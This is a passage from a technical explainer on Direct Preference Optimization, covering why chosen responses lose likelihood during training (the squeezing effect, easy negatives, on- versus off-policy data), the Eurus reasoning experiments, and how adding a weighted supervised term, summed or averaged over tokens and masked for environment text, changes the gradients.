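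With β = 0.1 and both probabilities at 0.1 in the reference model, the derivatives of the loss with respect to π⁺ and π⁻ start at −0.5 and +0.5. If π⁻ drops to one in a million while π⁺ stays the same, they become −0.24 and +24,000. Most of this contrast comes from differentiating with respect to the probabilities rather than their logarithms. An optimiser adjusts parameters, and the DPO gradient on the parameters weights the two log-likelihood gradients equally, by β · σ(−margin). In the example, the 100,000-fold drop in π⁻ only reduces that weight from 0.05 to 0.024 for both responses. This reduction can explain why a chosen response that has lost probability does not recover it. The initial loss must have another cause, and Yan and colleagues themselves point to the tokens and patterns that the two responses share.

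A small network with four prompts and ten possible responses illustrates this loss of probability. Four responses are chosen, four are rejected, and two never appear in the training pairs. The eight responses in the data start with a probability of 0.12 each. The chosen responses gain probability early in training, then lose it as the two unseen responses gain. The example exaggerates the effect because the network trains on the same pairs for 500 epochs, while real DPO often makes a single pass through the data.

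### The squeezing effect

Pushing down an output that is already unlikely can take probability from almost everything else. Ren (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning*, a doctoral thesis that builds on joint work with Danica Sutherland, calls this the squeezing effect and derives it from the softmax. Consider one step that lowers the log-probability of a single token while the hidden embedding stays fixed. It reduces that token's score by an amount proportional to 1 minus its probability. It also raises every other token's score in proportion to that token's own probability. The most likely token therefore gets the biggest boost. Here is one such step with four tokens, where D is the rejected token and B the chosen one:

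| Token | Before | After pushing D down | After pushing D down and B up |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.80 | 0.893 | 0.667 |
| B | 0.12 | 0.068 | 0.272 |
| C | 0.07 | 0.038 | 0.058 |
| D | 0.01 | 0.002 | 0.003 |

In the middle column, D started with a probability of only 0.01, yet B lost 0.052 and C lost 0.032. All the lost probability went to A. The effect is stronger when the rejected token is less likely and when the distribution has a sharper peak.

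DPO also pushes the chosen response up, which reverses the outcome for B in the last column. One update raises the scores of A and C and the other lowers them by the same amount, so the changes cancel. A single step on two tokens that follow the same text produces no squeezing, a problem that Ren acknowledges and that Razin and colleagues also raised.

Ren argues that the cancellation rarely lasts beyond the first difference between the responses. After "I think" in one response and "I don't" in the other, the next tokens follow different texts, so the push down on a token in the rejected response has no matching push up in the same context. The leftover effects can build up over many tokens and training steps. To test this, Ren trained a simple model that predicts each token from the one before it, using a vocabulary of 16 tokens and random training sequences. Training on positive examples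 alone flattened the predicted distributions. Adding an equal number of negative examples made them more peaked, even though the two kinds of update had equal strength.

Ren describes three effects on the probability of a chosen response in a real dataset. Training on the response itself raises it, while training on the rejected response in the same pair lowers it to the extent that the two are similar. Each rejected response in the other pairs also lowers it slightly, and with thousands of pairs the combined effect can be large. This combined effect grows during training because rejected responses become less likely.

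Ren looked for this third force in models with up to 2.8 billion parameters, each trained on 5,000 preference pairs. During DPO, nearly every kind of response that Ren tracked lost probability, including random strings of English words that resembled neither response in the pair. Their probabilities fell much faster than during supervised fine-tuning at the same learning rate. To find where the probability went, Ren fed the model the chosen response and recorded the log-probability of its top-ranked token at each position. This log-probability kept rising, even when random words replaced the chosen response as context.

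In *Gradient-Gated DPO*, Mouiche and Bahi (2026) measured the pattern in Pythia-410M, a model with 410 million parameters. They trained it on 5,000 pairs from Anthropic-HH, a dataset of conversations in which people chose the more helpful or less harmful reply.

| Output | Change in log-likelihood |
|---|---|
| Chosen responses | −11.90 |
| Rejected responses | −26.35 |
| Model's top output | +5.85 |

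Training widened the gap between the chosen and rejected responses by 14.45 log units, so it went well by the measure that DPO optimises. But the chosen response fell by 11.90 log units, which made it almost 150,000 times less likely. Unrelated responses fell further, by 24.76 log units according to the paper's text and 27.55 according to its table.

If unlikely rejected responses cause the fall, pushing them down less should help. Mouiche and Bahi shrank the rejected term whenever the rejected response was already improbable, and the chosen responses then gained about 1.2 log units. This is good evidence that continued suppression of unlikely responses drives the fall in this model. It does not isolate the effect of squeezing, because a weaker push on the rejected response also does less harm to a chosen response that resembles it.

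Another test gave less support. Ren had proposed supervised fine-tuning on both the chosen and rejected responses before DPO, so that the rejected ones start out more likely. When Mouiche and Bahi tried this, the chosen responses still fell by 12.20, although unrelated responses lost less probability than before.

The factor σ(−margin) should restrain such updates. According to *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025), a study of models that process images and text, this factor is often too weak, and squeezing comes from "easy negatives", rejected responses for which the loss is already small but the gradient is not. The formula makes this plausible, since with β = 0.1, a difference of 20 between the two log-ratios still leaves σ(−margin) at 0.12, about a quarter of its starting value.

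### How the causes fit together

These explanations mostly describe different parts of one process. The entanglement formula gives the effect of any small training step on a single pair, and the CHES score estimates when that effect will be negative. The squeezing explanation adds the influence of other pairs. Earlier supervised training determines how much the chosen response's probability can still rise, and the fading gradient limits its chances of recovering after a fall.

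No single cause explains all the observations. Squeezing as Ren describes it cannot explain the one-prompt experiments, because both tokens follow the same text and there are no other pairs. Similarity between the chosen and rejected responses cannot easily explain why random strings of words lose probability, since such strings resemble neither response.

The source of the responses also matters. Outputs sampled from the model itself (on-policy data) usually start with a higher probability than outputs from elsewhere (off-policy data), so training takes longer to push the rejected ones into the range where squeezing is strong. In the small network of Yan and colleagues, the probability of the chosen responses peaked at about 0.6 when both kinds of response started out likely, and little probability went to unseen responses. They then trained Baichuan2-13B, a 13-billion-parameter model, on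 mathematics problems. On-policy pairs raised the share of answers with full marks from 32% to 37%, while off-policy pairs lowered it to 27%. The rejected responses also lost probability most slowly with on-policy pairs. In a 33-billion-parameter version, however, both kinds of data raised the share from 44% to 47%. Because the on-policy and off-policy responses came from different sources, the comparison does not separate the effect of probability from that of quality or style.

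On-policy sampling does not guarantee that the chosen response gains probability, because two samples from the same model can be very similar. A larger model does not guarantee it either. Mouiche and Bahi found that the log-probability of chosen responses in Anthropic-HH fell by 6.24 in Qwen1.5-7B but by only 0.06 in LLaMA-7B, a model of about the same size. On UltraFeedback, it rose by 1.13 in LLaMA-7B and fell by 7.33 in Pythia-410M. LLaMA-7B may have been stable partly because DPO changed it very little, since the log-probability of its rejected responses fell by just 0.88 on Anthropic-HH.

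## Why the level matters in tasks with few correct actions

A fall in the chosen response's probability does no harm if the outputs that gain probability are just as good. Yuan, Cui and colleagues (2024) argue in *Advancing LLM Reasoning Generalists with Preference Trees* that the harm depends on the task. They had found that DPO made their model worse at mathematics and programming. They reason that preferences in conversation are relative and a prompt can have many valid answers, so it matters little that DPO ignores the absolute reward level. In reasoning tasks, correct answers are far fewer than incorrect ones, so they expect models to benefit when training raises the implicit reward of the correct ones.

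Suppose training lowers the probability of the chosen output by 0.30. If the prompt asks for a short poem, perhaps 60% of the lost probability moves to other good poems, and the total probability of a good output falls by 0.12. If the prompt is a hard mathematics problem and only 1% moves to other correct solutions, the total falls by 0.297.

Small drops in the probability of a correct step compound over a long task. An agent that must take 20 correct steps in a row succeeds 36% of the time if each step is correct with probability 0.95, but only 12% of the time at 0.90. Tasks of this length are common in agent research. *Watch Every Step! LLM Agent Learning via Iterative Step-Level Process Refinement* (Xiong, Song et al., 2024) applies the argument to agents and uses expert trajectories of up to 10 turns for online shopping and up to 20 for simulated household tasks. These success rates assume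 that a single mistake ruins the attempt. If the agent can repair half of its mistakes, they rise to 60% and 36%.

The argument has a gap, because the number of wrong outputs does not determine how much probability they gain. Almost every possible string of tokens is also a bad answer to a request for a poem, yet a trained model gives such strings hardly any probability. The probability that the model already assigns to each output matters more. *Stable Preference Optimization* (2025) contains a theorem showing that, under DPO, probability can flow to outputs outside the pair, particularly those that were likely to begin with. If displaced probability spreads in proportion to the probabilities the model already assigns, roughly 80% of it lands on correct solutions when the model solves a problem 80% of the time, and roughly 2% when it solves the problem 2% of the time. The argument would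 then apply mainly to problems that the model usually gets wrong.

### The Eurus experiments

The evidence comes from Eurus, a family of open models for reasoning. To train them, Yuan, Cui and colleagues built UltraInteract, a dataset of 86,000 problems in mathematics, programming and logic, chosen because GPT-3.5 Turbo failed on them. A model attempts each problem step by step, often with a Python interpreter, and GPT-4 comments on its mistakes. After a wrong attempt, the model tries again, for up to five turns. The dataset has 220,000 pairs, each with one correct and one incorrect action. The correct actions came mostly from GPT-3.5 Turbo and stronger models, and the incorrect ones from four open models.

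The researchers first fine-tuned Mistral 7B on the correct actions and on general conversations. They then trained three versions of this model, one each with DPO, KTO and NCA. KTO and NCA are alternatives to DPO that score each response separately, so their losses depend on the absolute reward level. All three versions used the same pairs, β = 0.1 and one pass through the data.

| | Supervised model | DPO | NCA | KTO |
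|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 12 tests | 46.5 | 44.5 | 48.1 | 48.8 |
| LeetCode (competition programming) | 20.0 | 8.3 | 14.4 | 18.9 |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 32.6 | 28.3 | 34.2 | 33.2 |
| Programming over several turns | 15.4 | 20.6 | 21.3 | 19.1 |
| Mathematics over several turns | 28.4 | 32.4 | 38.7 | 43.6 |
| Final implicit reward of chosen responses | – | −1.26 | 0.16 | 0.40 |

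DPO lowered the score on eight of the twelve tests. During DPO training, the implicit rewards of the chosen and rejected responses both fell while the margin between them grew. Under KTO and NCA, the chosen responses' reward rose and stayed positive. A reward of −1.26 at β = 0.1 means the log-likelihood fell by 12.6, which makes a response about 300,000 times less likely. Spread evenly over 500 tokens, that fall lowers each token's probability by only 2.5%.

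The researchers also tried DPO on a model with 70 billion parameters, but the run failed because the rewards fell towards minus infinity. KTO raised the average from 57.1 to 58.4, and NCA raised it to 59.0. Nothing in the DPO loss prevents such a collapse, but an unstable optimiser could also cause one.

In the conference version of the paper, Yuan, Cui and colleagues (2025) replaced the 70-billion-parameter model with others and softened their claim from DPO "hurts" performance to "sometimes hurts". The results for one added model, Llama-3-8B, support the original claim. DPO lowered its average score from 46.6 to 42.4, and the chosen responses' final reward was −2.7. Its score fell most on SVAMP, a set of short arithmetic word problems, from 82.2 to 54.1. This drop is hard to explain by what the model had learned before DPO, since it could already solve most of these problems.

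Yuan, Cui and colleagues point out that ranking the three methods by the final rewards of their chosen responses gives the same order as ranking them by average score. With only three methods, two unrelated rankings would agree by chance one time in six. The rankings also don't fully match for Llama-3-8B, where NCA scored slightly higher than KTO (49.6 against 49.4) despite a much lower final reward (0.33 against 1.07). For the 7-billion-parameter model, all three methods did worse than the supervised model on LeetCode, even when the final reward was positive.

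DPO's gains on the multi-turn tests are also hard to reconcile with the argument, which predicts the most damage in long interactions. The researchers attribute part of the gain to the data, because supervised training had used only single turns and preference training gave the model its first practice with whole interactions. The gain from practice could have hidden some damage, but the experiment cannot separate the two effects.

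The training data also affected how DPO compared with the supervised model. The conference version reports average scores for Llama-3-8B on several versions of UltraInteract:

| Preference data | Supervised model | DPO | NCA | KTO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, multi-turn | 46.6 | 42.4 | 49.6 | 49.4 |
| Original, split into single turns | 46.6 | 47.1 | 48.6 | 48.1 |
| New responses from open models | 49.5 | 49.1 | 49.7 | 51.4 |
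| Original and new combined | 50.6 | 51.0 | 50.8 | 52.2 |

DPO causes a large drop in score only in the first row. For the new version of the data, the researchers replaced all responses from GPT models with responses from open models. More than half of these came from Llama models, the same family as the model being trained. This fits the mathematics experiment by Yan and colleagues, in which off-policy pairs did harm and on-policy pairs helped. So a small number of correct answers is not enough to make DPO harmful. But DPO scored below KTO in every row, which is consistent with some lasting disadvantage in reasoning.

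Results from the same models better support the claim about conversation. On MT-Bench, a test of conversational ability scored out of 10, DPO raised the Llama-3-8B model's score from 6.82 to 7.44, while KTO reached 7.27 and NCA 7.14. In the 7-billion-parameter model, all three methods reached 7.38. DPO improved conversation in the same runs where the chosen responses lost probability and average reasoning scores fell.

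### An absolute-reward loss for reward models

Yuan, Cui and colleagues also applied their idea to a separate reward model, which scores responses but does not write them. They trained it with the Bradley-Terry loss and, on the UltraInteract pairs, added a loss on the absolute rewards:

L_abs = −log σ( r(x,y⁺) ) − log σ( −r(x,y⁻) )

The term L_abs pushes the reward of a correct response above zero and that of an incorrect one below zero. The Bradley-Terry loss is the same for rewards of 6 and 5 as for rewards of 0.5 and −0.5, but L_abs is 5.01 for the first pair and 0.95 for the second.

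The researchers tested the result on RewardBench, which measures how often a reward model gives the better of two responses the higher score.

| Training loss | Reasoning | Difficult chat | Average of four categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both terms | 87.0 | 65.3 | 82.4 |
| Bradley-Terry only | 77.5 | 59.9 | 78.3 |
| Absolute-reward loss only | 84.2 | 58.5 | 80.8 |

The benefit was smaller when the reward model picked the best of 16 answers from another model. Adding the absolute-reward loss raised accuracy from 56.3% to 57.3% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and from 16.9% to 17.3% on MATH. But accuracy fell from 50.0% to 47.0% on HumanEval, a programming test.

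When Yuan, Cui and colleagues trained a reward model only on UltraFeedback, a dataset of general conversations, adding the loss lowered the reasoning score from 56.5 to 45.6 and the score on difficult chat from 44.1 to 36.0. They take this to confirm that absolute rewards matter mainly in reasoning. The loss probably misled the model because it pushes the rewards of rejected responses below zero. Rejected responses in UltraInteract are wrong, but those in UltraFeedback may still be good, even though they are worse than the responses they are paired with.

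These results show that a reward model can learn more with labels of correct and incorrect than from comparisons alone. They provide little evidence about lost probability, because a reward model's scores do not have to sum to 1, so one response can lose reward without another gaining it. RewardBench also checks only the order of two scores, so adding a constant to every score would not change the results.

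In *Surgical Post-Training*, Lin and Han (2026) applied a loss of the same form to the policy's implicit rewards. They collected 4,000 mathematics problems that Qwen3-8B had answered wrongly and asked Gemini 2.5 Pro to correct each solution with as few edits as possible. When they trained Qwen3-8B on these pairs with DPO, the implicit reward of the corrected solutions stopped growing in the later stages, while that of the wrong solutions dropped sharply. Lin and Han conclude that DPO mostly suppresses errors and does too little to reinforce correct reasoning, and they report larger reasoning gains with the absolute loss. The problem was milder than in Eurus, since DPO only stopped raising the reward of the corrected solutions.

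### One chosen wording and all correct answers

These reward curves track the solutions in the dataset, but a model's accuracy depends on the total probability of all correct solutions, and the two can move in opposite directions. Any single long solution is so improbable that accuracy would not visibly change if its probability fell to zero. A drop in its probability matters only if the same training also makes other correct solutions less likely.

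In a one-word experiment by Razin and colleagues, Llama-3-8B almost stopped answering "Yes" and gave other spellings of the word instead. Similarly, a model that becomes less likely to write "x = 10" may become more likely to write "the answer is 10".

The earlier calculation with 0.30 of probability also left out the rejected response, which usually loses probability too. If the chosen solution to a mathematics problem loses 0.30 and the rejected one loses 0.25, other outputs gain 0.55.

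| Output | Before | After, if 60% lands on correct solutions | After, if 1% does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen solution | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Other correct solutions | 0.10 | 0.43 | 0.11 |
| Rejected solution | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Other wrong solutions | 0.20 | 0.42 | 0.74 |
| All correct solutions | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.21 |

The DPO loss improves equally in both cases, because the rejected solution has fallen by a larger factor than the chosen one. In general, if the chosen solution loses a, the rejected one loses b, and a share q of the total lands on other correct solutions, the probability of a correct answer changes by

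q(a + b) − a

It rises whenever q is greater than a/(a + b), which is 55% in the example. If the rejected solution loses much more than the chosen one, a small q is enough.

Measuring q in a real model would require sorting the outputs that gain probability into correct and incorrect ones. *Rethinking DPO* (2025) confirms by experiment that probability moves from the pair to other outputs, but does not sort those outputs by correctness. Other studies provide indirect evidence.

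The number of good answers is a poor guide to q, as one result shows. When Razin and colleagues used preference pairs to train Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse unsafe requests, its refusal rate fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. There are many ways to word a refusal, yet much of the lost probability went to responses that complied with the request. The damage that the Eurus argument limits to reasoning can therefore also occur in conversation.

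Shi, Land and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Likelihood Over-optimisation in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, found a difference between tasks that fits the argument better. They trained models with 7 and 35 billion parameters using DPO and two related methods, and tracked the likelihood of the chosen responses. On 433 varied prompts, the models did best against competitors when this likelihood was in the middle of its range. A slight fall made the outputs more diverse, which seemed to help, but a larger fall let less suitable tokens become more likely than those in the chosen responses. On two sets of factual questions, which usually have one right answer, models with a higher likelihood did better across the whole range. But the likelihood was measured on UltraFeedback responses, not on answers to those questions. The models with a higher likelihood may have done better because training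 had changed them less, so they had forgotten fewer facts.

The closest measurement of total correct probability comes from reinforcement learning. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning* (2025) separates training on a model's correct answers from training on its wrong ones. It reports pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled answers is correct. Pass@1 estimates the average total probability of a correct answer under the sampling settings. Penalising only wrong answers improved pass@k across the whole range of k. According to the paper's analysis, the penalty moves probability from wrong steps to alternatives that were already plausible under the model, and enough of these were correct to raise accuracy. Reinforcing only correct answers raised pass@1 but made answers less diverse and lowered pass@k for large k.

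This result contradicts the assumption that probability displaced in a reasoning task mostly lands on errors. But it does not show that DPO is safe in general, because the penalised answers were the model's own, and removing a mistake that a model often makes frees a meaningful amount of probability. Many of the rejected answers in the original Eurus data came from other models and may have been unlikely from the start. Pushing down unlikely answers frees almost nothing, so a is large compared with b, and q must be close to 1 to keep accuracy from falling.

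## What the supervised term does to the gradient

One way to keep the chosen response from losing probability is to add the supervised fine-tuning loss on that response to the DPO loss, with a positive weight α:

L = L_DPO − α · log π(y⁺|x)

The gradient on one pair becomes

∇L = −( β · σ(−margin) + α ) · ∇ log π(y⁺|x) + β · σ(−margin) · ∇ log π(y⁻|x)

In plain DPO, the gradient pushes the chosen response up and the rejected one down with the same strength, β · σ(−margin). The supervised term adds α to the upward push only. With β = 0.1 and α = 1, training starts with an upward push of 1.05 on the chosen response and a downward push of 0.05 on the rejected one.

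The extra push also outlasts both DPO pushes, which fade as the margin grows, as it usually does when the probability of the rejected response approaches zero. A push of α on the chosen response remains, so that response can still recover probability it lost early in training. The effect of this push fades only as the response's probability approaches 1, because the gradient of its log-likelihood then shrinks to zero.

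### A loss that depends on the absolute level

If both log-ratios rise by the same number c, the DPO loss stays the same but the combined loss falls by αc. For example, the two earlier policies with a margin of 1 have log-ratios of +5 and −15 for the chosen response. Both have a DPO loss of 0.313, but with α = 1, the second policy's combined loss is 20 higher.

The reference model's probabilities never change, so the supervised term equals −α/β times the implicit reward of the chosen response, plus a constant. It is therefore a loss on the absolute reward level. It falls linearly as the reward rises, whereas the absolute-reward loss that Yuan, Cui and colleagues used for their reward model flattens out once the reward is well above zero.

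In the example with three responses and a single preference for a over b, the combined loss is

L = log( 1 + ( π(b) / π(a) )^β ) − α · log π(a)

Neither part of the loss can be negative. The supervised part is zero only when π(a) = 1, and the DPO part is then zero too because b has no probability left. For any positive α, the loss therefore has exactly one minimum, with all the probability on a. At α = 1, the policy that puts half its probability on c has a loss of 0.69, and the policy that puts 99% on c has a loss of 4.61. The reference model's loss is 1.49, so moving nearly all the probability to c now raises the loss instead of lowering it.

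The supervised and DPO losses share a minimum only when the judges agree. Suppose three of four judges prefer response a to response b. The supervised loss is lowest when the policy copies these proportions, with a probability of 0.75 on a and 0.25 on b. At β = 0.1, the DPO loss is lowest when a is about 59,000 times as likely as b. Under the combined loss, the best policy's probability for a is 0.77 if α is 1 and 0.9999 if α is 0.01. A large α therefore pulls the policy towards copying the mix of chosen responses, even when most judges favour one of them.

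### Where the added probability comes from

The two terms take probability from different outputs. Consider one position in the text with four possible tokens, where B is the chosen token and D the rejected one. With the hidden embedding fixed, each term pushes on the tokens' scores as follows, before multiplication by its coefficient:

| Token | Probability | DPO term | Supervised term |
|---|---|---|---|
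| A | 0.80 | 0 | −0.80 |
| B (chosen) | 0.12 | +1 | +0.88 |
| C | 0.07 | 0 | −0.07 |
| D (rejected) | 0.01 | −1 | −0.01 |

The DPO term does not change the scores of A and C, as in Ren's single-step example. The supervised term lowers the score of every competing token in proportion to its probability, so most of the reduction falls on A, even though A appears in neither response. This counteracts the shift of probability to outputs outside the pair.

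In a real network, the two responses also share parameters. Write k for β · σ(−margin), and g⁺ and g⁻ for the gradients of the two log-likelihoods. The entanglement formulas for a small step then become, in units of the learning rate,

change in log π(y⁺|x) ≈ (k + α)‖g⁺‖² − k⟨g⁺, g⁻⟩

change in log π(y⁻|x) ≈ (k + α)⟨g⁺, g⁻⟩ − k‖g⁻‖²

The chosen response gains probability if ⟨g⁺, g⁻⟩ is below (1 + α/k)‖g⁺‖². In plain DPO the limit is ‖g⁺‖². An earlier invented case had ‖g⁺‖² = 4, ‖g⁻‖² = 9 and ⟨g⁺, g⁻⟩ = 5, and both responses lost probability. With k = 0.05, the value at the start of training for β = 0.1, different weights have these effects:

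| α | Change in chosen | Change in rejected | Change in gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.05 | −0.20 | +0.15 |
| 0.002 | −0.04 | −0.19 | +0.15 |
| 0.02 | +0.03 | −0.10 | +0.13 |
| 1 | +3.95 | +4.80 | −0.85 |

A weight of 0.002 on the supervised term is too small to reverse the fall in the chosen response's likelihood. A weight of 0.02 has the intended effect. A weight of 1 raises the likelihood of the rejected response even more than that of the chosen one, because the gradients for the two responses point in similar directions.

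*Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization* (Pang, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) reports the same side effect in experiments with Llama-2-70B-Chat, using pairs of correct and incorrect solutions to school mathematics problems. Supervised fine-tuning on the correct solutions also raised the log-likelihood of the incorrect ones, and the two log-likelihoods stayed close. Training with the combined loss, which the paper's Iterative RPO method uses, raised the log-likelihood of the correct solutions and lowered that of the incorrect ones.

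### Supervised training beforehand, or a larger β

Developers often fine-tune on the chosen responses before DPO, as the documentation for the training library Swift recommends. This changes the model that DPO starts from but adds no term to its gradient, so the loss still doesn't change if the rewards of both responses later fall by the same amount.

Pang and colleagues trained models with plain DPO and with the combined loss, starting each from both the original chat model and a version fine-tuned on the chosen solutions. The chosen solutions became less probable under plain DPO, especially in the fine-tuned version, but more probable with the supervised term from both starting points. The margin between chosen and rejected solutions kept growing in all four runs, so it would not have revealed this difference on its own. Fine-tuning first made no difference to accuracy after one round of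 training with the combined loss.

The larger fall in probability after fine-tuning is consistent with Rafailov and colleagues' argument that the probabilities of responses the reference model has already learned have little room to rise. Unlike fine-tuning beforehand, a supervised term during DPO can respond to a fall as it happens.

Raising β from 0.1 to 0.5 strengthens both DPO pushes equally at the start of training, from 0.05 to 0.25 each, but they also fade sooner. Once the two log-ratios differ by 20, each push is 0.012 at β = 0.1 but only 0.00002 at β = 0.5. A larger β also reduces the supervised term's relative weight early in training. The DPO push never exceeds β, so the ratio α/β indicates how strongly the supervised term can dominate.

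### Summing or averaging over tokens

The same value of α can mean very different things, because some papers sum the supervised loss over the tokens of a response and others average it. Pang and colleagues divide by the length of the response, |y⁺|:

−α · log π(y⁺|x) / |y⁺|

In *Watch Every Step!*, a study of shopping and household agents, Xiong and colleagues add a supervised term to the DPO losses with a weight of 1. The term uses the log-likelihood of the successful trajectory without dividing it by length.

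Suppose a chosen response has 500 tokens, with β = 0.1 and α = 1. The standard DPO loss uses summed log-likelihoods, so at the start of training its gradient with respect to each token's log-probability has magnitude 0.05. A summed supervised term has a gradient of magnitude 1, which is 20 times as large. An averaged term has a gradient of magnitude 1/500, or 0.002, which adds only 4% to the DPO gradient.

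The averaged term overtakes the DPO push only when 0.1 · σ(−margin) drops below 0.002. This happens at a margin of about 3.9, when the two log-ratios differ by 39. The point at which it overtakes depends on length:

| Tokens in chosen response | DPO push per token at the start | Averaged supervised push per token | Margin at which they are equal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 1.4 |
| 500 | 0.05 | 0.002 | 3.9 |
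| 5,000 | 0.05 | 0.0002 | 6.2 |

For long responses, an averaged term has most of its effect late in training, on pairs that the model already ranks correctly by a wide margin. A summed term with these settings outweighs DPO throughout training, because the DPO push cannot exceed 0.1. This makes training closer to supervised fine-tuning with a small preference term than to DPO with a small correction.

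In the experiment by Pang and colleagues, an averaged term was enough to reverse the fall, although for a solution of 150 tokens it would have added only about 13% to the initial upward push. Such a small addition can be enough because DPO's upward and downward pushes partly cancel when the two responses are similar. According to the entanglement formula, an extra 13% reverses the fall if ⟨g⁺, g⁻⟩ exceeds ‖g⁺‖² by less than 13%. As the margin grows, the same term can also offset larger overlaps.

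Averaging also changes the balance between examples. With a summed term, a 2,000-token trajectory contributes 40 times as many equally weighted token gradients as a 50-token response. Averaging gives both examples the same total weight, so each token of the longer one counts for less.

Software can offer both forms. In NVIDIA's *Source code for nemo_rl.algorithms.loss_functions* (2025), the loss function multiplies the DPO and supervised terms by separate weights and has a separate switch for averaging each one. For the 500-token response with β = 0.1 and both weights set to 1, the switches have the following effect at the start of training:

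| DPO term | Supervised term | Supervised push divided by DPO push |
|---|---|---|
| Summed | Averaged | 0.04 |
| Summed | Summed | 20 |
| Averaged | Averaged | 20 |
| Averaged | Summed | 10,000 |

When both terms are averages, their ratio no longer depends on the length of the chosen response. Averaging the DPO term is a known variant. According to Hugging Face's *Paper Index*, Tülu 3 divided each log-ratio by the length of its response to reduce DPO's bias towards certain lengths.

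Outside DPO, NVIDIA's code uses a third form of the supervised loss, which divides by the number of tokens in the whole batch, so longer responses count for more than shorter ones. A developer who copies α from a paper therefore needs to know which form the original program used, because a training script that reuses a standard fine-tuning loss may not match the paper's formula.

### Which outputs to imitate

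DPO only needs the chosen response to be better than the rejected one, but the supervised term makes the model more likely to write the chosen response regardless of the rejected one. The chosen response should therefore be good in its own right. In mathematics and agent tasks, developers usually ensure this by checking the outcome.

Pang and colleagues apply the supervised term to the model's own correct solutions. In each round, the current model writes 30 solutions to every problem, and a program sorts them into correct and incorrect sets by comparing their final answers with the known one. The human-written solution from the dataset joins the correct set, so that set is never empty. They then draw ten pairs per problem, each with one solution from each set, and return to the start of a set when they reach its end. If the model never solved a problem, the human solution is the chosen response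 in all ten pairs, and the supervised term trains on it ten times. They drop problems that have no incorrect solutions.

The program checks only the answer, so a solution with faulty reasoning can still count as correct if it ends with the right number. The supervised term then makes that reasoning more likely.

Xiong and colleagues trained their agents to imitate an expert, GPT-4, keeping only the trajectories in which it succeeded at the task. To find an agent's mistakes, they let the agent take over at each step of an expert trajectory. They estimated the value of the agent's action and the expert's by having a fixed copy of the agent finish the task five times after each action and averaging the rewards. If the agent's action was worse by more than a set threshold and its attempt also ended with a lower reward, they stored the rest of the expert's trajectory as chosen and the rest of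 the agent's as rejected. A second set of pairs compares whole trajectories. The supervised term uses the successful trajectories from this second set, so it also trains on early steps that the agent may already get right.

In *Agentic-DPO*, which also imitates expert actions, the model being trained proposes four actions at each of the expert's steps. The program discards any that it cannot parse or that are the expert's action in a different format, then uses the most probable remaining action as the rejected example for DPO. Without this filter, DPO could lower the probability of a correct action just because its arguments are in a different order from the expert's.

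A model's own successful trajectories are usually more probable under the model than an expert's, so imitating them changes its style less. But they only include what the model can already produce. Expert trajectories can demonstrate actions that the model would rarely find, although their wording may be improbable under the model. In the mathematics experiment, fine-tuning on the human-written solutions barely raised the probability of the model's own correct solutions. This suggests that imitating one human solution per problem does little to make other correct solutions the model might write more likely. Training on several sampled solutions directly raises the probability of more of them.

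### Masking the environment's text

In the DPO margin, the environment's probabilities cancel between the policy and the reference model. The supervised term has no reference model to cancel them, but they don't depend on the policy's parameters, so their gradient is zero. Xiong and colleagues can therefore write their supervised loss as a sum over actions alone.

The training code has to exclude observations from the supervised term, because a language model assigns a probability to every token in its input, including the text of a web page. In the training data format of Xiong and colleagues, the chosen part of a trajectory contains observations as well as actions. One example task is to buy a yellow radio alarm clock for less than $70. The chosen continuation selects the colour yellow, receives an updated page, and then buys the clock. The rejected continuation buys it without selecting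 a colour. The supervised term should raise the probability of the two clicks and of the short written thoughts before them, but not of the page between them.

Suppose a trajectory has five actions of 60 tokens each and five observations of 400 tokens each. Without a mask, 87% of the tokens in the supervised loss would be page text from the observations, and the model would mostly learn to predict websites. If the program masks the observations but still divides the loss by all 2,300 tokens, each action token has a weight of α/2,300 in the gradient. Dividing by the 300 action tokens instead makes that weight almost eight times as large. NVIDIA's code divides by the number of unmasked tokens.

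### Weights in published recipes

Pang and colleagues tried weights of 0.25, 0.5, 1 and 2 in the first round and used 1 in all their experiments, with β = 0.1. Xiong and colleagues also used a weight of 1, with β between 0.1 and 0.5, but summed the loss. Regularized Preference Optimization, which Liu and colleagues derived from uncertainty about the reward, uses a much smaller weight, listed by Hugging Face as 0.005, with β = 0.01. *Agentic-DPO*, from July 2026, uses a weight of 0.5 and sets β to 0.008 divided by the square root of the length of the longer action.

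The weights are easier to compare as a ratio of the supervised push to the DPO push at the start of training. For a chosen response of 500 tokens, and a rejected one that is no longer, the formulas give:

| Recipe | α | β | Supervised push divided by DPO push |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iterative RPO | 1, averaged | 0.1 | 0.04 |
| *Watch Every Step!* | 1, summed | 0.1 to 0.5 | 4 to 20 |
| Regularized Preference Optimization | 0.005 | 0.01 | 1 if summed, 0.002 if averaged |
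| *Agentic-DPO* | 0.5, summed | 0.008 / √500 | about 2,800 |

The ratio for *Watch Every Step!* counts only the DPO loss on whole trajectories. A second DPO loss compares the continuations after a mistake, and the ratio is about half as large where both losses apply. Both this study and the one by Pang and colleagues use AdamW, which scales its updates by the recent size of the gradients, so the relative size of the supervised and DPO terms matters more than their absolute size.

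The DPO term can still matter despite the ratio for *Agentic-DPO*. The model has already had supervised training on the expert actions, so it predicts many of their tokens well, and the supervised gradient on those tokens is small. *Agentic-DPO* adds the supervised term to stop the expert action from losing probability while DPO lowers the probability of the alternative, and to keep the model's actions in a valid format.

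*Agentic-DPO* also proves that the two terms initially work in the same direction under certain conditions. Suppose that rejected actions are samples from the reference model, and that training can adjust the score of each action separately. On average, DPO then pushes each action down in proportion to its probability, as supervised fine-tuning does. The combined gradient with respect to the scores is

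( α + β/2 ) · ( π_ref − q )

where q is the distribution of the expert's actions. With α = 0.5 and β = 0.008, the supervised term supplies more than 99% of this first step, even before the division by length. The result applies only at the start, when the policy still equals the reference model. After that, the factor σ(−margin) differs between pairs, so the average DPO push no longer has this simple form.

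Mixed Preference Optimization, a 2024 method for models that reason about images and text, combines three losses. According to Hugging Face, it gives a weight of 0.8 to DPO, 0.2 to a loss that classifies individual responses as good or bad, and 1 to the supervised loss.

### Settings in training libraries

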